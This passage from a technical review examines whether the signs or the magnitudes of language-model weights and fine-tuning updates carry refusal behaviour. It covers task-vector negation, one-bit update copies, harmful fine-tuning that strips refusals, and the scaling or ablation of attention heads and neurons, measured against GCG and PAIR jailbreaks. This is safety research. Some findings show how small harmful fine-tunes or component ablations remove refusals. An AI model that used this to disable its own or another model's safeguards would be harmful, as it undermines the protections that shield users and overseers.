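| Learned magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% | 72.40% | 68.35% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.60% | 71.89% | 68.38% |

The learned signs recovered the original accuracy in all three cases, whereas the learned magnitudes were hardly better than random numbers. The signs also settled early. Signs taken from the tenth pass through the data already brought accuracy to within about a point of the original with AC/DC and RiGL, and within two points with STR.

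The same experiments are the main evidence against sign lock-in as a general rule. By the end of training, about half of the signs in these networks differed from their starting values, as many as if they had been chosen again at random. Pruning pushes weights to zero, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because many signs also flipped, and kept flipping later in training, when Gadhikar and colleagues trained networks from scratch with the list of surviving weights fixed in advance. Sakai and Ichikawa measured unpruned networks in much shorter runs, mostly on text, and it isn't clear which of these differences explains the conflicting results.

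Every network in the table was fully trained after the reset. The learned signs gave training a good starting point, but training still had to find the magnitudes. The signs alone, with random magnitudes, would not give 74 per cent accuracy. An engineer adjusting the refusals of a finished model faces a different problem, because she wants to change some part of the weights and then use the model with little or no further training.

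### Models that store sign and scale apart

Heavily compressed language models come closer to that situation. In a ternary model, each weight in the main matrices is a code of −1, 0 or +1 multiplied by a positive scale shared with a group of other weights. A code takes about 1.58 bits to store, compared with 16 for an ordinary weight. Changing a scale is a positive rescaling, and changing a code can flip a weight's sign, so researchers can do each separately.

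In *RoleQ*, Knittel, Helbling and Pfister (2026) trained the scales with the codes frozen. They first converted Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with eight billion parameters, to ternary form. Matrices that read from the residual stream got one scale per row, and matrices that write to it got one per column. The conversion lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 per cent, from 76.8 to 33.3. It also raised the model's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 7.0 to 22.4.

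They then adjusted the scales and a set of multipliers in the normalisation layers so that the ternary model's next-token probabilities matched the original model's on 3,200 short passages. They trained the logarithm of each scale, which keeps the scale positive. The scales and multipliers make up 0.024 per cent of the model's parameters. MMLU rose to 47.6 and perplexity fell to 11.3. A 14-billion-parameter model gained about as much on MMLU, from 44.7 to 59.7.

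This is good evidence that rescaling a fixed sign pattern can change a language model's behaviour considerably, even with only one multiplier per row or column. But the training only repaired abilities that rounding had damaged, and it left the model's MMLU score 29 points below the original's.

The codes also seem to limit how much scale training can help. When Knittel and colleagues applied the same training to codes from another conversion method, PT²-LLM, MMLU rose from 26.5 to 36.7, a smaller gain and a lower final score. The two methods differ in other ways, so the codes may not be the whole reason. In another variant, the team gave selected rows and columns a second layer of ternary codes with its own scales. This raised MMLU from 33.3 to 56.0 before any scale training and to 62.8 after it. Adding codes thus helped more than retraining the scales, but it took an extra 0.57 bits per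 weight, far more information than the retrained scales contain.

In *Low-Rank Ternary Adaptation for Fine-Tuning Transformers*, Manolache, Li and van Gemert (2026) changed the codes but not the scales. Their adapter multiplies each code by +1, 0 or −1, which keeps it, sets it to zero or flips its sign. To avoid training a separate choice for every weight, the adapter combines two small grids. It tiles the matrix with copies of one grid, and the other grid determines whether each copy is kept, negated or set to zero. For a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, which has about 4.2 million weights, the two grids have 5,120 entries in total.

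The team trained this adapter on a ternary version of Llama-3.2-1B from three starting patterns. "All-ones" sets every entry to +1, "balanced" uses equal numbers of +1 and −1, and "normalised" uses random signs and slightly varied sizes. The accuracies are averages over nine standard tests.

| Starting pattern | Weights with flipped sign | Weights set to zero | Average accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
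| No adapter | – | – | 33.2% | 86.5 |
| All-ones | 0% | 0.84% | 35.1% | 45.7 |
| Balanced | 26.21% | 0.85% | 35.3% | 44.6 |
| Normalised | 26.02% | 1.22% | 34.9% | 52.0 |

In Manolache and colleagues' own results, the all-ones adapter flipped no signs and did about as well as the other two, so deleting fewer than 1% of the weights was enough for nearly the whole gain. This makes it hard to accept their claim that the improvement came mainly from the rearranged signs.

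The 26 per cent may not represent real sign flips. An adapter that starts with −1 in half its entries would immediately wreck the model, so the team first multiplies the stored weights by the same pattern, which cancels the adapter's initial effect. If they then compared the final weights with those altered stored weights, about half of the non-zero weights would appear to have flipped before any training. The reported share for the balanced pattern is close to that, at 49.21 per cent of non-zero weights. The experiment is a weak test in any case, because all the ternary versions score far below the uncompressed model's average of 50.2 per cent.

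In a one-bit model, a weight can only be plus or minus its scale, so the smallest possible change is a sign flip, which moves the weight by twice the scale. *Neagari* (2026), a software report by sbenjam1n that has not been peer reviewed, describes a search for useful flips in two such models, Bonsai 1.7B and Bonsai 8B. The program flips a random group of signs and keeps the change if the correct next token becomes more likely relative to a wrong one over a set of test prompts, and if results on a set of control prompts do not worsen too much.

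Between 27 and 47 per cent of the flips passed, depending on the task. But all except about one of the 2,252 accepted flips (99.96 per cent) left the top prediction unchanged on every test prompt. Typical effects were about ten thousand times smaller than the gap between the leading tokens. Scores on four benchmarks did not change significantly. The patched 8B model scored 86.05 per cent on mathematics problems, against 85.29 for the unpatched model, a difference that could easily be chance.

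The author then focused the search on two prompts where the smaller model copied a passage instead of extracting the relevant part. The resulting flips corrected both. Of 78 new prompts on which the original model made the same mistake, the altered model got six right, or 7.7 per cent. All six were about law or medicine, the subjects of the two training prompts. The author had set a threshold of 20 per cent in advance for a general improvement, and interprets the result as memorisation.

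Unlike the paired flips that leave a network's output exactly the same, each of these flips changed the output very slightly. They show that a one-bit model can tolerate many small groups of flips, but none of those found in this search gave it a general skill. A method that used gradients to choose many flips together might do much better.

### The missing test on refusals

No published experiment appears to have compared two ways of changing a model's refusals at a matched budget: adjusting the weights' magnitudes with their signs frozen, and flipping their signs. The studies above measured performance on image recognition, text prediction, exam questions and similar tasks, and none reports a refusal rate or an attack success rate.

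Such an experiment would train two copies of one model on the same safety data. In one copy, each weight would keep its original sign, and training would change only its magnitude. In the other, the magnitudes would stay fixed, and training would choose which signs to reverse. The researchers would then compare attack success and over-refusal in the two copies.

Matching the budgets is difficult because an update's size can be measured in more than one way. In squared distance, the usual measure, reversing one weight of 0.4 is as large a change as moving about 711 weights by 0.03 each. A budget based on distance therefore allows very few flips among large weights, while one based on the number of altered weights lets the flipped copy move much further from the original. A fair comparison would report both measures and include a third copy with the same number of random flips, to separate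 what the model learned through the chosen flips from the general damage that flipping does.

The copy with frozen signs would probably learn to refuse. Safety training usually moves weights by small amounts, so freezing the signs would interfere only with weights already close to zero. But we would learn little about a safety dial from that result alone, because a separate multiplier for every weight gives almost as much freedom as ordinary training. A more informative test would allow one multiplier per row or column, as Knittel and colleagues did, but train the multipliers on refusals instead of general text. Their scale training for the eight-billion-parameter model took two hours on a single A100 processor, so the test should need little compute.

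## Whether the sign of an update carries safety

Safety training raises some weights and lowers others, so the update has signs of its own. Researchers have studied these signs more than those of the weights themselves, and some of their tests include harmful requests. One question is whether reversing the whole update, so that each weight moves by the same amount in the opposite direction, also reverses the change in behaviour. Another is how much of the new behaviour remains if an engineer keeps the sign of every entry in the update but discards its size.

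### Reversing a whole update

To reverse an update, an engineer gives it a negative coefficient, so the weights become W − αΔW. In the straight-line model of refusal, a request's margin becomes m₀ − αg. If the update made the model more likely to refuse a request, its reverse makes refusal less likely by the same amount in log-odds. This symmetry should hold for small changes but breaks down for larger ones, because the α² terms that the straight line leaves out have the same sign whether α is positive or negative. A large update and its reverse may therefore do some of the same damage.

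To reverse a LoRA's update, the engineer has to negate either factor B or factor A, but not both. Some other adapters multiply each internal number by a learned factor l instead of adding a matrix. Such an adapter makes a change of l − 1, so reversing it means using a factor of 2 − l. For instance, the reverse of a factor of 1.2 is 0.8, not −1.2.

In the best-known early demonstration, from 2022, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, which raised the share of toxic text in its output from 4.8 to 57 per cent. They then subtracted a multiple of that update from the original model, which reduced the share from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and raised perplexity on ordinary text only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random update of the same size left toxicity at 4.8 per cent, so the improvement came from reversing that particular direction. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments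 reduced toxicity only to 1.8 per cent.

GPT-2 is a small, old model with no safety training, and writing toxic text differs from answering a harmful request. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested refusal more directly in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on ordinary programming exercises, which weakened its refusals as a side effect. Separately, they fine-tuned the chat model on 1,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, and reversed the sign of that update to get a safety vector. They then added this vector to the programming model, using an earlier method called RESTA. This raised the model's safety score from 69.99 to 98.76 on harmful requests, and from 27.44 to 78.60 on jailbreaks. An automatic judge assigned the scores, and higher is safer.

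Reversing an update can evidently restore refusals, but here it also hurt the skill the model had just learned, lowering its score on a programming test from 19.02 to 14.88 per cent. The main comparison doesn't include over-refusal, so some of the gain in safety may come from the model refusing more requests of every kind.

*Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at this kind of collateral damage in models that control a simulated robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. One model could perform ten tasks, such as opening a drawer. For each task, the team trained a specialist from a common starting model and computed its update. They then subtracted one specialist's update from the ten-task model and tested the result on all ten tasks.

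For the drawer task, they also compared subtraction with addition at the same size. Subtraction cut success on the task from nearly 100 per cent to 0, while a control task stayed at 100 per cent. Addition left success at 50 per cent on the drawer task and 90 per cent on the control. The two operations had different effects but not opposite ones, since adding the update for a skill also made the robot worse at that skill. This is probably because the model was already good at opening drawers, so a large step in either direction took it away from weights that worked. Adding a safety vector to a model that is already safe could overshoot in the same way.

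Subtraction worked less cleanly on the other tasks. At a coefficient of 1, it suppressed five of the ten tasks while leaving the controls partly intact. For two more, every control task failed along with the target, and the last three were not suppressed. Suppressing those three took a coefficient of at least 1.25, and by 1.5 the robot could not complete any task. The team then tested the five suppressible tasks from new starting positions, using the best coefficient for each. All five still failed every time, but the controls kept on average only 52 per cent of their normal success rate, and for one target only 4 per cent.

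Subtraction might do less damage to a language model than to a model that controls a robot. A robot has to get a long series of movements right, and one early mistake can spoil everything after it, whereas a refusal is mostly settled in the first few words of a reply. The study still shows that a low score on the target task is weak evidence of a precise edit, since all ten tasks also score zero when the coefficient is too large. It also suggests that subtraction hides a skill more than it erases it. After 250 steps of retraining, the edited robot opened the drawer in 17 of 20 trials, while a model that had never learned the task failed all 20.

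### Keeping the signs and discarding the sizes

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, wanted to store many fine-tuned versions of one model cheaply. Their method keeps the original weights at full precision and replaces the update to each weight matrix with

c · Sign(ΔW)

Sign(ΔW) contains +1 where training raised a weight and −1 everywhere else, and c is a single positive number for the whole matrix. It starts as the average magnitude of ΔW's entries, which gives the smallest squared error. For example, an update of (0.03, −0.01, 0.02, −0.02) becomes (0.02, −0.02, 0.02, −0.02).

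This seems drastic, but the copy still points in nearly the same direction as the original. The usual measure of how well two directions agree is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. For an update with N entries dᵢ, the cosine between the update and its sign-only copy is

cos = Σ c|dᵢ| / (c√N · √(Σdᵢ²)) = (mean of |d|) / (root mean square of d)

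The scale c cancels because a positive multiplier can't change a direction. If the entries are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their root mean square is σ and the mean of |d| is σ√(2/π). The cosine is therefore √(2/π), or about 0.80.

Keeping the magnitudes and randomising the signs gives a very different result, because each entry then contributes +d² or −d² to the sum with equal probability and the contributions cancel. For a matrix with 16.8 million entries, the cosine would typically be within about 0.0004 of zero. In this sense the signs contain most of an update's direction. But the calculation is not specific to neural networks, and would give 0.80 for any long list of normally distributed random numbers. The result also depends on the update being spread over most of the weights. If only 1 per cent of the entries were non-zero, all of one size, the cosine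 would be 0.1 instead of 0.80.

A cosine of 0.80 is also a weaker match than it sounds, because reversing a random 10 per cent of the signs while keeping all magnitudes gives the same cosine. With c at its starting value, the sign-only copy equals 0.64 times the original update (2/π, the square of the cosine) plus an unrelated remainder about half as long as the original. We might therefore expect it to have a weaker version of the original effect, plus some noise. Raising c would strengthen both the effect and the noise.

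BitDelta's results are broadly consistent with this. Liu, Xiao and colleagues tested copies with the starting value of c, then tested them again after tuning c for each matrix to match the full fine-tuned model's outputs on 800 short passages of web text. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

| Model and test | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Signs, starting scales | Signs, tuned scales |
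|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat, TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat, GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 | 20.24 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 |

With the starting scales, the 7B model kept about a third of its gain on TruthfulQA and half of its gain on mathematics, while the 70B model scored below the original model on TruthfulQA. Tuning one number per matrix recovered most of the losses. The signs were the same before and after tuning, so the size of the update matters a good deal even when its signs are all correct.

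Signs were also a better use of storage than a low-rank copy of the update, which keeps only its strongest independent directions. For the 7B model, a rank-128 copy takes about as much memory as the signs, but it scored 11.83 on GSM8K after tuning, below the 13.57 that the model scored before fine-tuning.

None of BitDelta's eight benchmarks measures refusal. The update that turns Llama 2 into Llama 2 Chat includes its safety training, so the compressed models would have been well suited to testing whether signs alone preserve it.

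### Does each sign have to be right?

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, tested how much the individual magnitudes matter. They kept the true signs of the update behind Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but drew each magnitude at random from a distribution with the right average. The model did about as well as with BitDelta's single magnitude, but changing the average quickly made the results worse.

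Tang and colleagues then changed the signs of some of the update's entries. They multiplied a random share p of the entries by a number k, and the rest by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which keeps the average multiplier at 1. A negative k flips the signs of the chosen entries. The edited models still performed about as well as the original over a range of settings, and Tang and colleagues conclude that this challenges the assumption that an update's signs are critical.

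The geometry makes this less surprising. Suppose p is 0.2 and k is −0.5, so that a random fifth of the entries change sign and shrink by half, while the others grow by a factor of 1.375. The cosine with the original update is again 0.80. The average multiplier is 1, so the edited update is the original plus unrelated noise. The experiment shows that a model can tolerate many wrong signs if the remaining entries are enlarged to compensate. It doesn't show that the model could do without the signs altogether. Reversing a random half of them without compensation would reduce the cosine to zero.

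Tang and colleagues also ruined the model without changing any signs. They multiplied each entry of the update by the gradient of the model's error at that weight. A negative product suggests that enlarging the entry would lower the error. They then multiplied the entries with negative products by 0.9 and enlarged the rest to compensate. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 26.76 per cent, compared with 76.19 when they shrank entries chosen at random. With a multiplier of 0.7, it fell to zero. When they shrank the negative entries instead, regardless of the gradient, accuracy stayed at 76.04 per cent.

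The difference is that random changes mostly cancel across billions of weights, while changes chosen for their effect on the error all push the same way. Tang and colleagues got equally bad results with multipliers above 1, which by the same estimate should have reduced the error. Many small changes that push the same way therefore probably add up to a change too large for a first-order estimate to predict accurately. These were tests of mathematics, but if refusals behave similarly, an engineer who wants to alter them needs to know which changes to an update act together on refusal, which a count of changed signs would not show.

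Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025), in *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, later refined the sign-only copy by giving each row or column of the sign matrix its own scale. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this averaged 70.23 per cent over five general tests, compared with 69.95 for one scale per matrix and 69.26 for the full update. Row and column scales also did better for Qwen3-14B, but did slightly worse than a single scale for Phi-4-reasoning. These gains are hard to interpret, because a rough copy is unlikely to contain more of the fine-tuning than the original. The tests probably depend mainly on abilities that the base models already had. The comparison includes neither the base models' scores nor any test of safety.

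### One-bit copies of harmful updates

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) report in *Quantized Delta Weight Is Safety Keeper* that a sign-only copy of an update often loses the harmful lessons of fine-tuning, even if it keeps most of what fine-tuning taught the model. They fine-tuned four chat models on 100 harmful examples, which can undo a model's refusals, and then replaced each update with its sign-only BitDelta copy. The table gives the attack success rate on 100 other harmful requests.

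| Model | Before harmful fine-tuning | Full harmful update | One-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 24% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 0% | 26% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | 37% | 93% | 69% |
| Qwen2-7B | 27% | 24% | 25% |

Compressing all of the fine-tuned Llama-2-7B model's weights to eight bits left its attack success rate at 24 per cent, so the protection came from compressing the update to one bit. This protection was strong in the Llama models and much weaker in Mistral. Harmful fine-tuning hadn't made Qwen less safe in this test, so there was no damage to undo.

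Some of the reported percentages can't be right. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5, and Liu, Sun and colleagues counted scores above 3 as successful attacks. For Llama-2-13B with the full harmful update, they report an average score of 3.69 and an attack success rate of 26 per cent. But the highest average possible at that rate is 3.52, with every successful attack scoring 5 and every other reply scoring 3. Several other rows have the same problem. The direction of the result is probably still sound, because both measures fall sharply for the two Llama models after compression.

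The one-bit copy also kept some useful behaviour. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B answered 48.2 per cent of questions correctly in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test. Fine-tuning on 2,000 ordinary instructions raised this to 63.9 per cent. The one-bit copy scored 57.6 per cent, so it kept 60 per cent of the gain. Liu, Sun and colleagues call better security with a bearable loss of usefulness a "free lunch".

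Compression may weaken both harmful and useful behaviour, with the model starting much further from one than from the other. This is a simpler explanation than harmful behaviour depending on the sizes of the entries and useful behaviour on their signs. As an invented example, suppose fine-tuning adds 5 to the log-odds of each of two behaviours, and the one-bit copy adds only 64 per cent as much, or about 3.2.

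| Behaviour | Log-odds at the start | Probability at the start | With the full update | With the one-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering a harmful request | −4 | 2% | 73% | 31% |
| Performing a useful task | −2 | 12% | 95% | 77% |

The same loss of strength cuts harmful answers by more than half but useful performance by only a fifth. The explanation does not require the signs to affect harmful answers and useful performance differently.

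Other results fit this account. Liu, Sun and colleagues also trained models to begin their replies with a harmless sentence about a watermark whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt. Llama-2-7B did so 95 per cent of the time with the full update but only 9 per cent with the one-bit copy. A model without this training would almost never write that sentence, so the update had to change its behaviour a lot. Mistral, by contrast, answered 37 per cent of harmful requests before any harmful training, so it needed less change, and even a weakened update could produce most of it.

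The TriviaQA results fit less well. In three tests on Llama-2-7B, with ordinary, harmful and mixed training data, the one-bit copy kept between 60 and 68 per cent of the gain, close to the 64 per cent expected from the geometry. But in Llama-2-13B, it kept only 46 per cent of the gain from ordinary instructions. Harmful fine-tuning lowered that model's accuracy from 54.3 to 45.4 per cent, and compression lowered it further, to 41.2. Merely weakening the update would have raised accuracy, so the noise must have mattered too. Liu, Sun and colleagues report that the compressed 13B model's outputs sometimes overflowed, which may explain part of the drop.

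The update from a short training run may also be harder to compress this way than the update from a long one. Models usually store weights in a 16-bit format that can't represent very small changes, so training on only 100 examples may leave many weights unchanged. BitDelta sets every zero entry in the update to −c, which adds noise and lowers the cosine, as in the example with 1 per cent of non-zero entries. Measuring the cosine for each update would show whether this happened.

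An obvious control would be to apply the uncompressed harmful update at a coefficient of 0.64. If attack success fell as far as it did with the one-bit copy, the protection would come from weakening the update rather than from its signs. Liu, Sun and colleagues did vary the copy's precision for Llama-2-13B. As they added bits, TriviaQA accuracy recovered and attacks became somewhat more successful, as we would expect if compression weakens useful and harmful lessons together.

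If this is the explanation, one-bit compression could weaken safety training in the same way. A company that stored its own safety update as signs might lose refusals that the training had just established. In these experiments, only the harmful update was compressed, and the refusals were already in the uncompressed chat model.

### Removing the entries that conflict with safety

An engineer could also use signs to decide which parts of an update to remove. Wu and colleagues designed a method of this kind, called IRR (identify, remove and recalibrate), for models that have lost some of their refusals through ordinary fine-tuning. They took the idea from TIES-Merging, a method for combining several updates that treats opposite signs as interference. IRR works as follows:

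1. Compute a safety vector by subtracting the weights of a model trained on harmful answers from those of the original, safe model.
2. Compare it, entry by entry, with the update from ordinary fine-tuning. If the two entries have opposite signs, or either is zero, the entry in the update becomes a candidate for removal.
3. Score how important each weight is for refusing. The score is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of a safe refusal, measured in the original model, so it is high for weights where a small change would strongly affect refusals.
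4. Among the candidates, select a fixed percentage with the highest scores and return those weights to their original values.
5. Adjust the remaining weights to make up for what the update has lost.

The adjustment in the last step uses the inverse of the Hessian matrix H, which describes how the model's error responds when pairs of weights change together. When IRR removes an entry dᵢ, it changes each remaining weight j by

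−dᵢ · (H⁻¹)ⱼᵢ / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Suppose two weights in the same row of a matrix multiply inputs that are nearly always equal. If IRR removes an increase of 0.03 from one of them, the formula adds about 0.03 to the other, and the row's output hardly changes. The model can therefore keep most of its new skill without changing the weights that matter most for refusing.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics, then tested IRR on it. Before fine-tuning, the chat model scored 99.95 for safety on harmful requests and 82.96 on jailbreaks. They compared IRR with DARE, which deletes randomly chosen entries of the update and enlarges the others.

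| Version of the mathematics model | Safety score, harmful requests | Safety score, jailbreaks | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 80.12 | 35.25 | 43.06% |
| Random removal (DARE) | 80.20 | 34.51 | 42.99% |
| Whole safety vector added (RESTA) | 99.26 | 76.98 | 41.93% |
| IRR | 99.56 | 79.65 | 42.91% |

IRR restored nearly all of the lost safety with almost no loss in mathematics performance. It made the programming model slightly safer than RESTA did on both measures and kept the programming score at 18.96 per cent, whereas RESTA reduced it to 14.88. The exception was a model fine-tuned on Chinese text, for which RESTA did better on jailbreaks, with 88.92 against 85.31. However, RESTA lowered that model's score on a Chinese exam from 36.85 to 33.03 per cent, while with IRR the score was 37.08.

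The choice of entries clearly matters, since random removal did not improve safety, but it's less clear how much the signs contribute. If an ordinary update and a safety vector are nearly unrelated, about half of their entries will have opposite signs by chance. The sign test would then exclude only about half of the entries, and most of the selection would depend on the importance scores. The table doesn't show how much each criterion contributes. The most direct test would be to remove the same number of equally important entries whose signs agree with the safety vector. If the signs matter, that should leave the model no safer than before, and possibly less safe. Removing the same number of entries by size alone would show whether IRR needs either criterion.

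## Scaling or replacing individual components

An engineer can also rescale parts of the finished model, such as individual attention heads, rather than the update. This requires no further training, and because the multipliers are positive, every weight keeps its sign. Tests of this approach provide the strongest evidence that rescaling alone can make a model safer.

### Strengthening the components that refuse

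In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) looked for three kinds of component in six open chat models of four to eight billion parameters. They used 51 pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as requests to explain how to make a bomb and how to make a model.

1. Detection heads give more attention to the changed word when it is harmful. A head's score is the attention from the prompt's last token to that word in the harmful prompt, minus the same figure for the harmless prompt, averaged over the pairs. For example, a head that gives 0.30 of its attention to "bomb" and 0.05 to "model" scores 0.25 on that pair.
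2. Refusal heads push the residual stream towards refusal while the model writes its reply. At each layer, the team averaged the stream's vectors over refusals and over helpful replies, and took the difference as the refusal direction d. If a head adds the vector o to the stream, its score is the dot product o·d, averaged over the refusals.
3. Safety neurons are the hidden units in the MLP blocks that score highest on the same o·d measure.

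The team then doubled the output matrices of the top 3 per cent of heads of each kind, and multiplied the down-projection columns of the top 1 per cent of neurons by 1.5. In Llama-3-8B, this changed about 31 heads of each kind and 4,600 neurons. These components seem to work together. When the team replaced the detection heads' outputs with those from the harmless prompt, the gap in refusal-head activity between the two prompts shrank by 20 to 35 per cent in five of the models, but by less than 1 per cent in Llama-3.

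The main test used GCG, an attack that appends a string of characters optimised against the model. The team chose the best combination of components for each model, scaled them, and then optimised new strings against the edited weights. Accuracy in the table is an average over four general tests.

| Model | Attack success, before | After | Over-refusal, before | After | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
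| Llama-3-8B | 23% | 2% | 38.8% | 45.3% | 1.5 points |
| Llama-2-7B | 47% | 13% | 69.4% | 64.2% | 2.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 64% | 38% | 31.6% | 48.3% | 2.0 points |
| Guanaco-7B | 90% | 82% | 19.7% | 26.2% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% | 30% | 18.8% | 28.0% | 4.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 17% | 26.1% | 35.9% | 1.6 points |

Chu and colleagues summarise this as a 26.5 per cent improvement in safety with a 1.7 per cent loss of accuracy. The improvement is in percentage points, as the average share of safe replies rose from 43.2 to 69.7 per cent. The accuracy losses in their results average 2.0 points, not 1.7. They also report attack success in the edited Qwen3 as both 11 and 17 per cent, but only 17 matches their average.

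These are large gains for a method that needs no training, but over-refusal rose in five of the six models, by almost 17 points in Mistral. Chu and colleagues call these changes marginal and suggest that scaling sharpens the boundary between harmful and harmless requests. Only the Llama-2 result clearly supports this. Their measurements help explain the rise in the other models. In Qwen3, the refusal heads contributed 0.98 along the refusal direction for harmful requests and 0.36 for harmless requests that resemble them. Doubling the heads should push the harmful requests further towards refusal, but it also pushes the harmless ones that way, because a fixed multiplier applies to both, whereas a trained gate sets a strength for each prompt.

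The useful range of multipliers is also narrow. The next table shows attack success when the team scaled only heads, again the top 3 per cent of each kind. The attack strings came from the original models.

| Multiplier for both kinds of head | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| 2 | 1% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 14% | 95% | 91% |
| 4 | 92% | 94% | 98% |

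Raising this setting from 2 to 3 for extra caution would make Llama-2 far less safe than it was originally. Some of the rise in replies judged unsafe may come from garbled text. In one set of 100 replies from original and edited models, the automatic judge rated 22 per cent of the edited models' replies unsafe, whereas a human annotator, who counted incoherent replies as safe, rated only 6 per cent unsafe. Scaling also damaged general ability. Raising only the detection multiplier from 2 to 3 cut Qwen3's score on the MMLU exam from 70.3 to 43.5 per cent. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) reports a similar limit from a search for safety-related layers. The researchers scaled one layer at a time, with scaling factors of 0.1 and 0.2, and many layers began to behave anomalously above 0.2.

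Once a multiplier is extremely large, increasing it further has almost no effect, because of RMSNorm. If a component adds the vector c to the residual stream r, multiplying c by α means the next block receives Norm(r + αc). As α grows, r becomes negligible and the result approaches Norm(c), which doesn't depend on α. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) describes this effect in components that lead a model to abstain when it lacks the information to answer. Multiplying them by 100 or by 1,000 gave nearly identical results, and in both cases the model still answered some questions on which it should have abstained.

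### How much depends on the choice of components

The improvement could come from choosing the right components or just from disturbing the network by the right amount. A researcher could test this by doubling the same number of randomly chosen heads, preferably in the same layers and with outputs of similar size. Chu and colleagues did not run this control. They did set random heads and neurons to zero, which barely changed the activity of the refusal heads, whereas removing detection heads or safety neurons reduced it sharply. But they did not measure attack success or strengthen any component in this experiment.

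The missing control matters because doubling random heads might also break many of the GCG strings. A program tunes each string to a model's exact weights, so many small disturbances can break it. In the same study, a defence called SmoothLLM cut average attack success in three models from 38 to 3 per cent by making random changes to the prompt, without changing the weights.

This can't be the whole explanation, because attack success still fell by about 27 points when the team tuned new strings to the edited weights. It fell by about 44 points with strings tuned to the original weights, which suggests that more than a third of that drop came from strings no longer fitting the model. Results also varied with the type of attack. PAIR, in which another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, succeeded 52 per cent of the time against the original Qwen3 and 6 per cent against the edited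 version. For Guanaco, PAIR's success rate only fell from 100 to 94 per cent.

Experiments that remove components provide better controls. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports a test of the 3,000 connections, out of about 261,000, that ranked highest for their influence on refusal. Removing them lowered the average log-odds of refusal on 64 harmful prompts from 4.9 to −9.7, while removing any of three matched random sets left it between 4.55 and 4.70. The effect of removal therefore depends heavily on which components are removed. Strengthening the influential components may still not help, because a model might need a certain head to refuse and yet gain nothing from a stronger version of it.

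Some components that appear essential to refusal may only control its wording. In *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026), switching off 0.1 per cent of MLP activations more than halved the refusal rate in six of eight models, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. In the four Llama models, the refusal rate fell by 54 points on average, but a judge model's score for harmful compliance rose by an average of only 6 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in the Qwen models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) describes a similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, with 50 neurons and 520 harmful requests. Most replies changed from saying the model could not assist to saying the request was illegal and unethical, and only three complied. Counting standard refusal phrases could have made what was mostly a change of style look like a collapse in safety.

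### Making components smaller

If some components make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests, scaling them down could make it safer. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) multiplied the output of one MLP block in TinyLlama-1.1B-Chat, a small 22-layer model, by a factor α. The model then responded to 12 harmful and 12 harmless requests.

| α | Harmful requests correctly refused | Harmless requests correctly answered |
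|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.40 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.33 | 3 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0.25 | 2 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| 0 (block's output removed) | 4 of 12 | 11 of 12 |

Shrinking the block to a third thus produced three refusals, with no loss on the harmless requests. But with a sample of 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the edited model's general refusal rate is wide, from about 5 to 57 per cent. If the edit were equally likely to add or remove a refusal, three changes would all be additions one time in eight. Andric also tried five reduced settings, which made a good result by chance more likely.

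The original model's score of zero may also partly reflect how it worded its replies, because a program counted a reply as a correct refusal only if it contained a refusal phrase and no harmful keyword. The keywords included "ransomware" and "self-harm", so "I can't help with ransomware" would not count. When Andric shrank or removed MLP outputs in three blocks of Llama-3.2-3B, nothing changed on the same requests. Andric presents the test as illustrating a method for documenting edits, and it shows only that one multiplier on one block can change a few replies.

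Other evidence also suggests that some components suppress refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identifies attention heads with this effect in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Scaling a small share of them to zero brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10 per cent. *SLDR* (2026) searched through whole layers and found that strengthening some raised refusal, while strengthening others lowered it.

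Whether to enlarge or shrink a component therefore depends on its effect. Suppose component i contributes an amount cᵢ to a request's refusal margin, the log-odds of refusing it. To a first approximation, multiplying the component's output by αᵢ changes the margin by

(αᵢ − 1)cᵢ

If cᵢ is 0.6, doubling the component raises the margin by 0.6. If cᵢ is −0.6, doubling it lowers the margin by 0.6, and shrinking it to a third raises the margin by 0.4. The multipliers are all positive, but the engineer has to know the sign of each component's contribution to choose them. She learns the sign by analysing how the network works, so pure rescaling still depends on structure.

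### Where refusal is stored

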